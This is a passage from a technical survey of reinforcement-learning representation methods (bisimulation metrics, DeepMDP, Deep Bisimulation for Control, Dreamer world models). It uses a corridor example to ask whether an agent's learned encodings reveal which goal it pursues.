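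Like the groupings, the metric depends on the reward function we supply. If we compute it for the end agent with the training reward, we get a difference of 4.8 for the metal, which is wrong for that agent. When we use the training reward, we assume that the agent learned the intended objective, but we don't know that it did.

The training reward can still be a good choice for other purposes. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) uses it to train an encoder so that distances between representations match bisimulation distances. The designers' reward is the right one there because the representation is meant to fit the designers' task. It would be a mistake to infer a finished policy's goal from the same distances.

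The metric can still help with a trained agent if we treat the reward as a hypothesis. We can compute the distances once for each goal the agent might have, then look for features where the results differ. For the coin and end agents, they differ for the metal but not for the wallpaper or the key. An experiment to tell the two agents apart should therefore vary the metal, in an environment where the agent can choose between metals. Only the relative sizes of the distances are meaningful, since multiplying a reward function by 100 multiplies every distance by 100 without changing the agent's behaviour.

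One might also try to recover the reward from the agent's behaviour and use it in the formula, but the distances would be no more reliable than the recovered reward.

### Following one policy

The original metric considers every action and makes no reference to any particular agent. Castro's on-policy metric considers only what a given policy π does:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ W(P_π(s), P_π(t))

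R_π(s) is the average reward the policy receives in s, and P_π(s) is the distribution over the states it reaches next. The definition no longer takes a maximum over actions, so it no longer requires comparing the same action in both states. In the example with rewards of K, an optimal policy takes a in one state and b in the other and earns K both times, so the distance is 0. Castro also proved that the values of s and t under π differ by at most d_π(s, t), a bound like the earlier one.

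That guarantee does not hold for the original metric when the policy is not optimal. For example, a policy might walk to the gold coin when the wallpaper is red and stand still when it is blue. Under this policy, the red and blue starting states with the key in hand have values of 5.3 and 0. The distance between them is 0 under the original metric and 5.3 under the on-policy metric. An on-policy metric can therefore separate states that differ only in a distractor, if the policy's reaction to the distractor changes the rewards it receives.

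An on-policy distance can be large even when the difference between two states has little effect on value. Suppose another policy pauses for one step when the wallpaper is blue, so it reaches the gold coin after six steps in the red corridor and seven in the blue one. The delay lowers the value by only about 0.5. But the metric compares rewards step by step, so it counts a difference of 10 at both the sixth and seventh steps. With discounting, these add up to 10 × 0.9⁶ + 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 10.1. This is more than twice the distance between gold and silver, so the delay seems to matter more than a tenfold difference in the coin's worth.

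A policy can also react to a feature in ways that don't affect the on-policy distance. The policy that keeps left in red corridors and right in blue ones, for example, collects the same rewards at the same times in both, so its on-policy distance between red and blue is 0.

These distances don't reveal the policy's goal, because the formula contains only the environment, the policy's behaviour and a reward function that we supply. The coin agent and the end agent behave identically in the corridor, so they have the same on-policy distances under any given reward function. With the designers' reward, gold and silver are 4.8 apart at the start both for an agent that cares about the metal and for one that doesn't.

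Castro applied the metric to trained agents for three Atari video games from Dopamine, a software library for reinforcement learning. He trained a small second network on each agent's internal representation of the screen to estimate the on-policy distance between pairs of game states. In Space Invaders, he measured how far each moment of play was from the first. The distance was low at the start of a game or level and peaked when the agent destroyed an alien. It was typically greatest just before the agent was killed. These are sensible divisions of the game, and raw pixel differences would not produce them. But the formula used the game score as its reward, and destroying an alien scores points, so an agent that shot aliens only to clear its path would produce the same peaks.

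MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", is an on-policy distance. Castro and colleagues draw the two next states independently and average the distances between them, instead of searching for the best pairing. This reduces the computation from about the fifth power of the number of states to the fourth. The distances can also be learned from recorded experience. Each update uses one step from each of two states, adds the reward gap to γ times the current estimate for the next pair, and moves the old estimate towards the result. The distance between two states is still an upper bound on the difference between their values under π.

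In the ordinary corridor, where nothing happens by chance after the start, MICo and Castro's earlier metric agree. They differ if the metal is random until the first step. The Wasserstein version then gives a distance of 0 between a red and a blue starting state, each with the key and an even chance of gold, because the best pairing matches gold with gold and silver with silver. The MICo distance is 0.9 × ½ × 5.3, or about 2.4, because independent draws match gold with silver half the time. The red state's MICo distance from itself is also 2.4, so the figure reflects the uncertainty about the metal, not the wallpaper's colour. Testing whether a feature matters with MICo therefore requires comparing the distance between two states with each state's distance from itself.

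### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the reward from the formula altogether. Their policy similarity metric is

d*(s, t) = D(π*(s), π*(t)) + γ W(P_π*(s), P_π*(t)),

where π* is an optimal policy and D measures how much its action probabilities differ between the two states. When there are finitely many actions, D is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the probabilities agree and 1 if the policy is certain to act differently.

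"Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" argues that comparing rewards can be too strict, because the same behaviour may earn different rewards in two places, and also too lenient, because different behaviour may earn the same rewards. Its main example is a game where an agent moves right and must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance from it. An on-policy bisimulation metric gives distance 0 to states that are equally far from the start, even if the obstacle is close in one and far off in the other. Under the policy similarity metric, the states at distance 0 before the jump are those equally far from the obstacle, which is what the agent needs to know to time its jump. In one set-up, networks trained using this metric solved 87% of unfamiliar versions of the game, against 41% with on-policy bisimulation.

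In the corridor, the optimal policy acts the same way for gold and silver, so their policy similarity distance is 0. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in some environments, every pair of states at policy similarity distance 0 has a bisimulation distance almost as large as the range of rewards allows.

The table compares starting states that differ in one feature. The states in the wallpaper and key rows have a gold coin. The agent holds the key in every state except one in the last row.

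| Feature | Original metric, coin reward | Original metric, end reward | On-policy metric, coin reward | Policy similarity metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Wallpaper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key | more than 5.3 | more than 5.3 | 8.8 | at least 1.9 |

The on-policy figure for the key counts a reward of 10 after six steps and another reward of 10 after ten, because the two copies of the agent never collect their coins at the same time. The policy similarity figure adds 1 and 0.9 from the first two steps, when the agent goes forward if it has the key and back if it doesn't.

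Agarwal and colleagues need optimal policies to compute their metric, and where they had none they used trained policies instead. That substitution is useful for studying a trained policy because the metric then needs only the environment and the policy's own actions, so nobody has to guess a reward. The metric also detects reactions that an on-policy bisimulation metric misses. For the policy that keeps left in red corridors and right in blue ones, the distance between red and blue is at least 1 at the square where the routes split.

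The metric measures only how the agent responds to a difference, though. The left-right habit produces a positive distance even though nothing is at stake. The coin's metal produces no distance in the corridor, whether or not the agent cares about it. At a fork with a gold coin on one branch and a silver coin on the other, swapping the coins would change the coin agent's actions and so produce a positive distance. A mere habit of taking gold would also produce one, unless the gold branch were longer.

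### Collapse when rewards are rare

On-policy metrics have a weakness that the original metric lacks. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved that, in the unweighted form, no on-policy distance can exceed

1 / (1 − γ) × the largest difference in reward between any two states under the policy.

If the policy never earns any reward, the right-hand side is 0 and every pair of states is at distance 0. This is true of an untrained agent that never picks up the key. Its on-policy metric does not distinguish gold from silver, having the key from lacking it, or one square from another. The original metric still puts gold and silver 4.8 apart when the agent is at the start with the key, because it includes the actions that lead to the coin even if the agent never takes them.

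Collapse is a particular danger when a network learns its policy and its representation together, as in the method of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues. Early in training the agent has found little reward, so the encoder learns to treat different states as the same, which makes it harder for the policy to find reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also found the opposite failure, where errors in the learned environment model feed back into the distances and make them grow without limit. They stop this growth by capping the size of the representations. To counter collapse, they add a reward for reaching states the model predicted badly, and they train the encoder so that a second network can infer the agent's action from two successive representations.

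These repairs help agents learn, but they also change what the distances mean. The bonus makes unpredictable features affect the distances, whether or not the task depends on them. Predicting actions preserves features that the agent can influence, such as its position, but doesn't help preserve the coin's metal, which no action affects. Until the agent begins to collect coins, an encoder trained this way could keep the agent's position and lose the metal, the only feature in the corridor that distinguishes the two goals.

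Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, prevent collapse in a different way, using a network that predicts the reward as a bell curve with a minimum width. The metric compares random draws from these curves in place of actual rewards. Two draws are almost never equal, so the average distance stays above 0 even where the agent has earned no reward. But if the curves are equally wide everywhere, every pair of states gets the same extra distance. Red and blue corridors then move apart as much as gold and silver ones do, so the distances cannot yet separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

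### Averages that hide differences

The on-policy metric compares average rewards. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that an average can hide how a policy behaves. In their example, a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of two states. The actions are a₀ and a₁ in one state, and a₀ and a₂ in the other. Action a₀ gives a reward of 0, while a₁ and a₂ each give a reward of 1. The average reward is ½ in both states, and the on-policy distance between them is 0 even though the policy acts differently in each.

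To fix this, they draw an action in each state, take the difference between the two rewards, and only then average over all the draws. Half of the four equally likely combinations pair a reward of 0 with a reward of 1, so the first-step gap rises from 0 to ½. They show that the value bound still holds after this change. They also let the balance between immediate and later differences adjust during training, which may suit learning but means that distances from different stages of training are no longer on the same scale.

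As with MICo, a positive value of the new gap may only reflect randomness within each state. If we compare the first state with itself and draw both actions independently, half of the combinations again pair a 0 with a 1, so the gap is again ½. The redefinition helps when one state always gives a reward of ½ and another gives 0 or 1 at random, because the gap between the constant-reward state and itself is 0. But the two states in the example have the same distribution of rewards and differ only in which actions produce them. The policy similarity metric, with the given policy in place of an optimal one, measures this difference directly. The action probabilities are (½, ½, 0) in one state and (½, 0, ½) in the other, so the first-step distance between them is ½, while each state is at distance 0 from itself.

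## What representations trained for a task keep and discard

A bisimulation metric specifies how far apart two states should be in an ideal representation. Real encoders learn their representations through training that reduces one or more losses, which are numbers measuring how badly the network does a task, such as predicting the next reward. Training tends to keep features that help with the task and discard those that interfere with it. Much of what an encoder represents therefore depends on the losses its designers chose, whatever goal the agent ended up with.

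### Separating the task from the noise

To study distractors, researchers need environments in which they know what counts as one. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* uses exogenous block MDPs, which split the hidden state of the environment into a task part s and a noise part ξ. The two parts change independently:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(ξ′ | ξ)

The action a affects only the task part s, and the reward depends only on s and a. The agent receives an observation, such as an image, that depends on both s and ξ. No two hidden states can produce the same observation, so a perfect encoder could recover s from the observation and discard ξ.

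In the corridor, the agent's position, the key and the coin's metal make up s, and the wallpaper is ξ. Like the wallpaper, the metal never responds to the agent's actions, so it could count as noise based on its dynamics alone. It belongs to s only because the designers' reward depends on it. Under the end agent's reward, the metal would be part of ξ.

The task part can also contain features that don't affect the reward. If the agent left footprints that had no effect on anything, they would still depend on its actions, so the definition would exclude them from ξ.

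### Predicting rewards and the next encoding

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained an encoder φ with two losses:

L_R = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = W(φP(s, a), P̄(φ(s), a))

The learned model R̄ predicts the reward from the encoding and the action, and L_R is its error. The learned model P̄ predicts the next encoding, and L_P is the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and φP(s, a), the true distribution of next encodings. Researchers often call P̄'s task self-prediction, because the encoder supplies both the input and the target.

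The reward loss makes the encoder distinguish gold from silver at the coin, since no single prediction fits rewards of both 10 and 1. Self-prediction then requires the encoding one step before the coin to include the metal, because the next encoding depends on it. The same applies to every earlier square.

Self-prediction alone would not have this effect. An encoder that turns every observation into 0 predicts its own next output perfectly, as Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reward prediction rules out such an encoder wherever rewards differ.

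Gelada and colleagues proved that if both losses are zero for every state and action, two states with different values never share an encoding. If the losses are small but not zero, the action values of two states that share an encoding can differ by at most

2(L_R + γK L_P) / (1 − γ),

where L_R and L_P are now the largest losses at any state and action. K limits how steeply values can change across the representation, and the bound covers policies that act on the encoding and respect this limit. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 times the bracket. The starting states with the key are worth 5.3 in a gold corridor and 0.5 in a silver one, so an encoder can merge them only if the bracket is at least 0.24.

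In practice, networks reduce the average loss over the states the agent visits, which is a weaker constraint. Suppose an agent reaches a coin on one step in a hundred, and gold and silver are equally common. An encoder that merged the two metals could predict a reward of 5.5 for both and be wrong by 4.5 each time, which would add only 0.045 to the average reward loss. Gelada and colleagues prove similar guarantees for average losses, but these only loosely limit the error in states the agent rarely visits.

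Neither loss penalises extra information. An encoder that kept everything, including the wallpaper, could bring both losses to zero, because the wallpaper never changes and so is easy to predict. So when we find the wallpaper in an encoder trained this way, we learn almost nothing about the agent.

### Matching bisimulation distances

Deep Bisimulation for Control, the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues, also pushes the encoder to discard things. It takes two recorded steps, i and j, and compares the distance between their encodings with an estimate of their on-policy bisimulation distance:

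J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(z̄ⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

The encodings are zᵢ and zⱼ, and ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their components. The rewards are rᵢ and rⱼ. P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next encoding as a bell curve, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for bell curves. A bar over an encoding means that training treats it as fixed, so training changes only the distance to fit the estimate.

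At the coin, the estimate is 9 between gold and silver and 0 between red and blue wallpaper. If the red and blue encodings are 3 apart, the loss for that pair is 3² = 9, and training moves them closer together. DeepMDP's losses have no term that penalizes this distance.

During training, the agent repeatedly acts, stores its experience and draws a batch of past steps, which the algorithm shuffles to form pairs. The algorithm then updates the policy, the encoder and the prediction model in turn. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their values. The critic's errors also adjust the encoder, so the bisimulation loss is not the only influence on it.

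Zhang and colleagues proved that an exact bisimulation representation includes all the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning everything that affects the reward now or later. A representation learned for one task should therefore work for any task whose reward depends on some of the same ancestors. They trained an encoder on a simulated walking robot, froze it, and successfully used it to train new policies for standing and running. They did not expect the encoder to work for picking up objects, because objects have no effect on the reward for walking.

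In the corridor, the causal ancestors of the designers' reward are position, key and metal. The loss pushes the encoder to keep all three, even if the policy turns out to be an end agent.

### Keeping what the agent can control

Some methods use no reward. An inverse dynamics model predicts which action the agent took between two successive states. An encoder trained to do this keeps what the agent's actions change. In *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) added a penalty on the size of the encoding, so that the encoder discards features that don't help predict the action.

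The one-step version is short-sighted. With the actions forward and back, the agent's position before and after a step is enough to work out what it did in the corridor. The encoder has no use for the key. Rudolph and colleagues therefore built a second encoder on top of the first, using a metric they call action-bisimulation:

d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c × the average over all actions a of W(P(s, a), P(t, a))

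Here ψ is the one-step encoder, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later differences count. The formula resembles a bisimulation metric, but it uses the difference in one-step encodings instead of the difference in rewards. When the agent pushes forward at the locked door, it moves only if it has the key. The new metric therefore separates states with the key from states without it, first at the door and then on earlier squares.

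They tested the difference on a grid with randomly placed obstacles, adding or removing one obstacle at a time and measuring how much the encoding changed. The one-step encoder reacted only to obstacles right beside the agent, while the action-bisimulation encoder reacted to more distant ones. When they put the agent in a closed corridor from which it could see obstacles outside, the encoding changed only when they added or removed obstacles inside the corridor.

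Under some assumptions, Rudolph and colleagues prove that their representation contains no information about features that the agent cannot control and that do not affect what it can control. One assumption is that the training data come from random actions, since non-random actions could be linked to irrelevant features. The agent cannot control the wallpaper or the coin's metal, and neither affects what it can control, so the encoder would discard both and keep the key.

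They acknowledge the problem, using the example of a visible goal location that no action can move. In their experiments, they used the encoder as a starting point and let later training with rewards change it. They also warn that the encoder can miss things the agent does control. If a corner of the screen displayed the last action, the inverse model could predict the action from that corner without using the rest of the image.

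Allen and colleagues show that training on inverse dynamics can also discard information needed to predict what happens next. They add a second training task, in which a classifier distinguishes consecutive states from randomly paired ones. In a 6 × 6 grid where the agent received only noisy images, the combined training recovered the grid's layout without any rewards. An agent that learned from these encodings did as well as one that received its true coordinates.

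That second job also favours keeping distractors that persist over time. The corridor's wallpaper stays the same colour for a whole episode, so a red observation followed by a blue one must be a random pair. Because the colour would help the classifier, training would favour keeping it in the encoding. The metal would be kept for the same reason, whatever its value. Rudolph and colleagues saw something similar in a different method, which predicts the first action between two states several steps apart. When videos played in the background, the method gave similar encodings to images with similar backgrounds, and they suspect this happened because successive frames were similar.

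### How well the methods remove distractors

Zhang and colleagues tested Deep Bisimulation for Control on nine simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, moving circles or natural videos behind the robot. A method based on pixel reconstruction generally did best with plain backgrounds, but with videos, theirs did substantially better than that method, DeepMDP and two others. In a highway driving simulator, its final score was 46.8% above the next best method's. Its car drove 179 metres on average, against 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, though DeepMDP had less severe crashes.

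*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* made a much larger comparison and reached a different result. It tested seven methods on 34 tasks, 20 with numerical measurements as the agent's input and 14 with images. Combining the tasks with different kinds and amounts of noise produced 370 configurations. Five of the methods, including Deep Bisimulation for Control and MICo, learned behavioural metrics. The other two were DeepMDP and plain SAC.

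Deep Bisimulation for Control consistently came last. DeepMDP and SAC did well on both numerical and image tasks, even though SAC has no special mechanism for removing distractors. SimSR, a metric method that also uses self-prediction, did best on numerical tasks. RAP, another metric method, did best on most image tasks, but the researchers kept its published settings, which give the metric almost no weight.

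The original experiments were less demanding than they looked. Zhang and colleagues left plain SAC out of their comparison on videos, but they included it in the driving task and remarked on how well it did. The later study also found that greyscale videos, the usual test in this line of work, are not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. The hardest setting was independent random noise in every background pixel.

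Scores alone don't show what an encoder discards, because an agent can do well with a cluttered representation. The researchers therefore introduced a denoising factor:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average distance between the encodings of two observations with the same task state but different noise. Neg is the average distance between the encodings of two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 4, the factor is 3/5, or 0.6. The factor reaches its maximum of 1 when changing the noise doesn't change the encoding.

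To isolate the metric's contribution, they trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone while an ordinary SAC agent collected the experience. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained on self-prediction alone. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement.

A simple change to the network, layer normalisation, often mattered more. It rescales each encoding to a standard average and spread. On one difficult task, in which a robot finger turns an object, it raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, while the score of Deep Bisimulation for Control stayed below 100.

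This may be partly because the loss only approximates the metric. The on-policy metric depends on what the current policy does, but the training pairs come from old experience. If the agent once stepped forward in a red corridor and once stepped back in a blue one, the estimated distance between the two corridors can be positive even though the colour had no effect.

Even the exact on-policy metric can keep a distractor when the policy is optimal. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 now, and another gives 1 now and 10 on the next step. With γ = 0.9 both are worth 10, so an optimal policy could choose the first when the wallpaper is red and the second when it is blue. The distance between the red and blue states is then |10 − 1| + 0.9 × |0 − 10| = 18.

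The denoising factor measures how well an encoder ignores what the experimenters have labelled as noise, but not whether the encoder keeps the features a goal might depend on. The factor equals 1 whenever Pos is 0 and Neg is not, so an encoder that kept only the agent's position, and lost the key and the metal along with the wallpaper, would get a perfect score. A separate test has to show whether an encoder kept a particular feature.

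### One maze, two learning algorithms

Even without an extra loss to shape the representation, the basic learning algorithm affects what an encoder merges. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents in a maze where six left-or-right choices lead to a goal. One agent learned with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the action probabilities directly and also estimates values. The networks were identical apart from their final outputs, and both agents learned to solve the maze.

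The researchers then compared the networks' internal activity for every pair of places in the maze, looking at two ways places can be alike. Two places are symmetric if an MDP homomorphism matches them, as with two junctions equally deep in the same wrong branch. Two places can also share a best action, such as "go left", even if they are at very different distances from the goal.

DQN's representations were similar for symmetric places and much less so for places that shared a best action. PPO's showed the opposite pattern.

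This contrast can be interpreted because the symmetric pairs of places and the pairs that shared a best action were largely different sets. Only 2.4% of all pairs were symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so a network organised by symmetry would show some similarity between places with the same best action. But only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were symmetric, far too few to explain PPO's pattern.

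DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data. DQN learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of data collection from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA(n), which estimates values like DQN but uses fresh experience like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices and retrained DQN and PPO in it. SARSA's representations followed the symmetries, as DQN's did, so the objective seems to be the main cause of the difference between DQN and PPO.

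In this maze, symmetric places also have equal values. DQN may therefore have organised its representation by value alone, without learning the symmetry itself. The researchers found the same contrast in a pole-balancing task and the video game Pong, but the symmetry signal was weaker, especially in Pong.

PPO's actor and critic shared one encoder in these experiments. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave each its own encoder in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of video games with many generated levels, and measured how much information the encodings held about four things. The table shows how each amount changed relative to a shared encoder.

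| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The rewards still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations were successive | −96% | +324% |

They also describe the smallest encoder an actor needs. In their example, an agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. Its actor needs two codes, one shared by all observations where accepting is best and the other by all observations where rejecting is best. The equivalent in the corridor is the action-only grouping, which keeps the key and drops the metal. The critic's encoder needs the metal to predict value.

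A critic may represent the metal even when an actor trained on the same reward in the same corridor does not. Finding the metal represented in one trained network but not in another therefore does not show that the first agent cared about gold.

### What follows when an encoder merges two observations

One inference from a representation to an agent's behaviour is valid, and it has two premises:

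1. The encoder gives observations x₁ and x₂ the same encoding, so φ(x₁) = φ(x₂).
2. The policy's action probabilities depend on the observation only through that encoding, so π(a | x) = f(a, φ(x)) for some function f.

Therefore π(a | x₁) = π(a | x₂) for every action a. If the premises hold for every pair of observations that differ only in wallpaper, the policy's choice of action at any moment cannot depend on which wallpaper is in view.

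The first premise requires the encodings to be exactly equal, which is rare in a trained network. A small difference may be harmless, but later layers can amplify it. If no action's probability changes by more than L per unit of distance between encodings, then it differs by at most Lδ between two encodings a distance δ apart, so a small δ is reassuring only if L is known and not too large. Halvagal and colleagues measured the average similarity of many pairs, and the denoising factor also uses averages, so neither establishes that any particular pair is merged.

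The second premise can fail because of how the network is built. If the actor and the critic have separate encoders, the critic's encoder doesn't limit what the actor does. The same is true if the policy has another input that bypasses the encoder, such as a second camera. Researchers should check the network's architecture before drawing conclusions from a merged pair.

A claim about goals needs more than these premises, because a finding that an encoder merges two features covers only the observations someone has tested. Suppose an encoder gives gold and silver coins the same encoding in every ordinary corridor. An image of a fork with one coin of each metal is unlike anything in training, so its encoding may still change if the coins swap places.

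An agent might also pursue a feature it cannot detect directly. If gold always lay on the left, an agent could go left to get the gold even though its encoder represented both metals the same way. We can rule out a goal that depends on the metal only if we know that the agent has no other clue to which metal is which.

If a representation encodes two states of the world identically, that can count as evidence against a goal that depends on the difference between them. Different encodings don't show that the goal depends on the difference, because f, which takes the encoding as input, can ignore the difference. Even a feature that the policy does use may be only a means to the goal.

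Memory makes even the valid inference harder to use. Allen and colleagues give an example with four states, two of which share an encoding. When an agent acts at random, a certain action taken from this shared encoding has a 50% chance of leading to a particular next encoding. Knowing the previous encoding and action can raise the chance to 100%, because they reveal which of the two states the agent is in. If the agent then repeats one action many times, it may have to remember back to the first of those steps to tell the two states apart.

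A network with memory may still act differently on two observations with the same encoding. For such a network, the first premise must require the two sequences of encodings and actions to match at every step up to the present. Zhang and colleagues treated a few stacked video frames as the full state and left explicit memory to future work. Halvagal and colleagues also excluded networks with memory from their analysis.

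An agent without memory can get a similar effect by using its surroundings. Suppose the corridor is two squares wide and the encoder registers the coin's metal only on the first square. The policy could move the agent to the left side for gold and the right side for silver, and keep it there. Ten steps later, the agent's position would still indicate the metal, and the agent could act on it. Any two observations that the encoder merges would still lead to the same action, but the agent's action at the end of the corridor would depend on the metal it saw at the start.

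## Why accurate pixel reconstruction does not show what an agent cares about

Some agents include a network that turns their internal representation back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, whatever the agent's goal is, so an image that shows the corridor in fine detail, down to the coin, does not show which of those details matter to the agent.

### How Dreamer learns from pixels

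A world model learns to predict how the environment will respond to actions. The Dreamer family of agents learns one largely by reconstructing images. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. At each time step, an encoder compresses the current image into a code z. A sequence model keeps a memory h, which it updates from the previous memory, code and action. Together, h and z form the model's state.

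A dynamics predictor guesses z from h alone, before the encoder has processed the new image. The model can therefore imagine a future by feeding its own guesses back in. Other networks use the state to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and a decoder uses it to redraw the image. Training minimises

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep.

L_pred is the sum of the errors in the redrawn image, the predicted reward and the predicted continuation. L_dyn trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's codes, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Each of these two losses stops affecting training once it falls below about 1.44 bits, to keep the encoder from collapsing to codes with no information. The image error is essentially the squared difference between the original and the redrawn image, summed over all pixels.

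The policy is a separate actor network that learns, together with a critic, from short imagined sequences of states. Neither network takes the reconstructed images as input, so deleting the decoder after training would not change how the agent chooses its actions.

### One decoder for opposite goals

The image error doesn't depend on reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses this to train a world model on the experience of an agent rewarded only for exploring. A second actor and critic learn the task, but the task reward does not affect the world model until a later adaptation stage. A researcher could attach two task actors to such a model, one trained to maximise the coin's worth and the other to minimise it. The two agents would have opposite goals but would reconstruct any given image identically, because they would share an encoder and a decoder.

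In the standard DreamerV3, reward prediction also shapes the encoder, so the reconstructed images may partly reflect the reward. But the designers set that reward, and it is the same whether training produces an agent that pursues the coin or one that pursues the end of the corridor. The policy can also affect the decoder by determining which images the model trains on, but the two agents take the same route through the corridor and see the same images.

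### A coin of four pixels

Many of these agents see images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in total, so a four-pixel coin takes up about 0.1% of the image. Suppose each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, and the coin differs from the wall behind it by 0.5 in each. If the decoder paints wall where the coin should be, the squared error is

4 × 3 × 0.5² = 3.

A decoder that draws the coin but gets every value in the image wrong by 1/64 has the same total squared error as one that leaves the coin out, since 4,096 × 3 × (1/64)² = 3. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, each value is off by about four steps, which few people would notice. A reconstruction can therefore be almost perfect by this measure even if the coin is missing.

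Confusing gold with silver adds even less to the loss. If the metals differ only in their blue value, by 0.6, a decoder that paints every coin halfway between them has an error of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. If pure red or pure blue wallpaper fills half the image and the decoder always paints it purple, the error is 2,048 × 2 × 0.5² = 1,024. The loss therefore gives the wallpaper's colour more than 2,800 times as much weight as the coin's metal. The weight depends on contrast as well as area, and because the errors are squared, an object with half the contrast has a quarter of the weight.

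A low weight doesn't guarantee that the model will miss the coin. With a plain background, a large network may have enough capacity to draw everything. The background made a large difference in Cup Catch, a simulated task in which a cup must catch a ball on a string. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) lists a DreamerV3 score of 957.1 out of 1,000 on the plain version. With driving videos behind the ball, DreamerV3 scored 27.9, worse than the 31.5 for random actions. The ball was equally small in both versions, so its size alone can't explain the failure. The paper's own agent, also called MuDreamer, learns its representation by predicting rewards, values and past actions instead of pixels, and it scored 904.5 with the videos.

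Pixel reconstruction can also have trouble with small objects on plain backgrounds. In *FOCUS*, a paper on robots that handle objects, Dreamer often reconstructed small, low-contrast objects as blurry shapes. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) made the important objects smaller in five control tasks, for example by shrinking the ball in Cup Catch to a twelfth of its size. Their agent, which has no decoder, clearly beat DreamerV3 on these tasks, although the two performed about equally on 20 standard ones. But randomly shifting the training images, a common technique in methods without a decoder, made their agent do much worse on the small objects, so pixel reconstruction is not the only technique that can lose them.

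A world model can predict the important frames as accurately as the others and still get the reward wrong. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) had world models predict 60 steps of Atari games and compared the predictions with real play under the same actions. A separate network estimated the rewards from the frames. The few steps where the player scored or the game ended had slightly less pixel error than the others, with a median ratio of 0.85. Yet replacing those steps with real frames removed a median of 70% of the error in total reward. Replacing the same number of steps, chosen for their large pixel errors, removed only 15%, about as much as replacing random steps (17%). The reward in this study was the game score, and an agent with a different goal might depend on different frames.

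### Tests with cluttered scenes

If the pixel loss favours whatever fills the image, distracting backgrounds should hurt reconstruction-based agents most. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, tested this on six simulated control tasks. Their baseline was a standard agent that also predicted its rewards and its own next encoding. Dreamer, a reconstruction-based agent, performed well without background videos, but with them it failed on some tasks and did worse than the baseline on most. Adding a reconstruction loss to the baseline also made it perform worse when the videos were present.

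Later comparisons with DreamerV3 found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) keeps the decoder but multiplies the image by a learned attention map before encoding it, then reconstructs only the filtered image. Islam and Huber trained each agent five times per task for 500,000 steps, with a different random video frame as the background at every step. Burchi and Timofte trained for a million steps, with three runs per task. The table gives average scores.

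| Comparison | Background | New method | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burchi and Timofte, 20 tasks | Plain | 784.7 | 739.6 |
| | Driving videos | 517.0 | 83.6 |
| Islam and Huber, 6 tasks | Plain | 708.4 | 777.3 |
| | Random video frames | 490.2 | 397.0 |

On the same walking task, DreamerV3 scored 737.8 with random frames and 164.7 with driving videos, so the different sets of tasks don't fully explain why it did so much better in one cluttered setting than in the other. The teams also used different footage, training lengths and implementations of DreamerV3, and it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

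TaskSense's advantage is also uneven. On one task, both agents scored below 2 with the random frames, and on another they scored almost the same. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense scored 474 on a running task where DreamerV3 scored 724, so its filter may have removed something useful.

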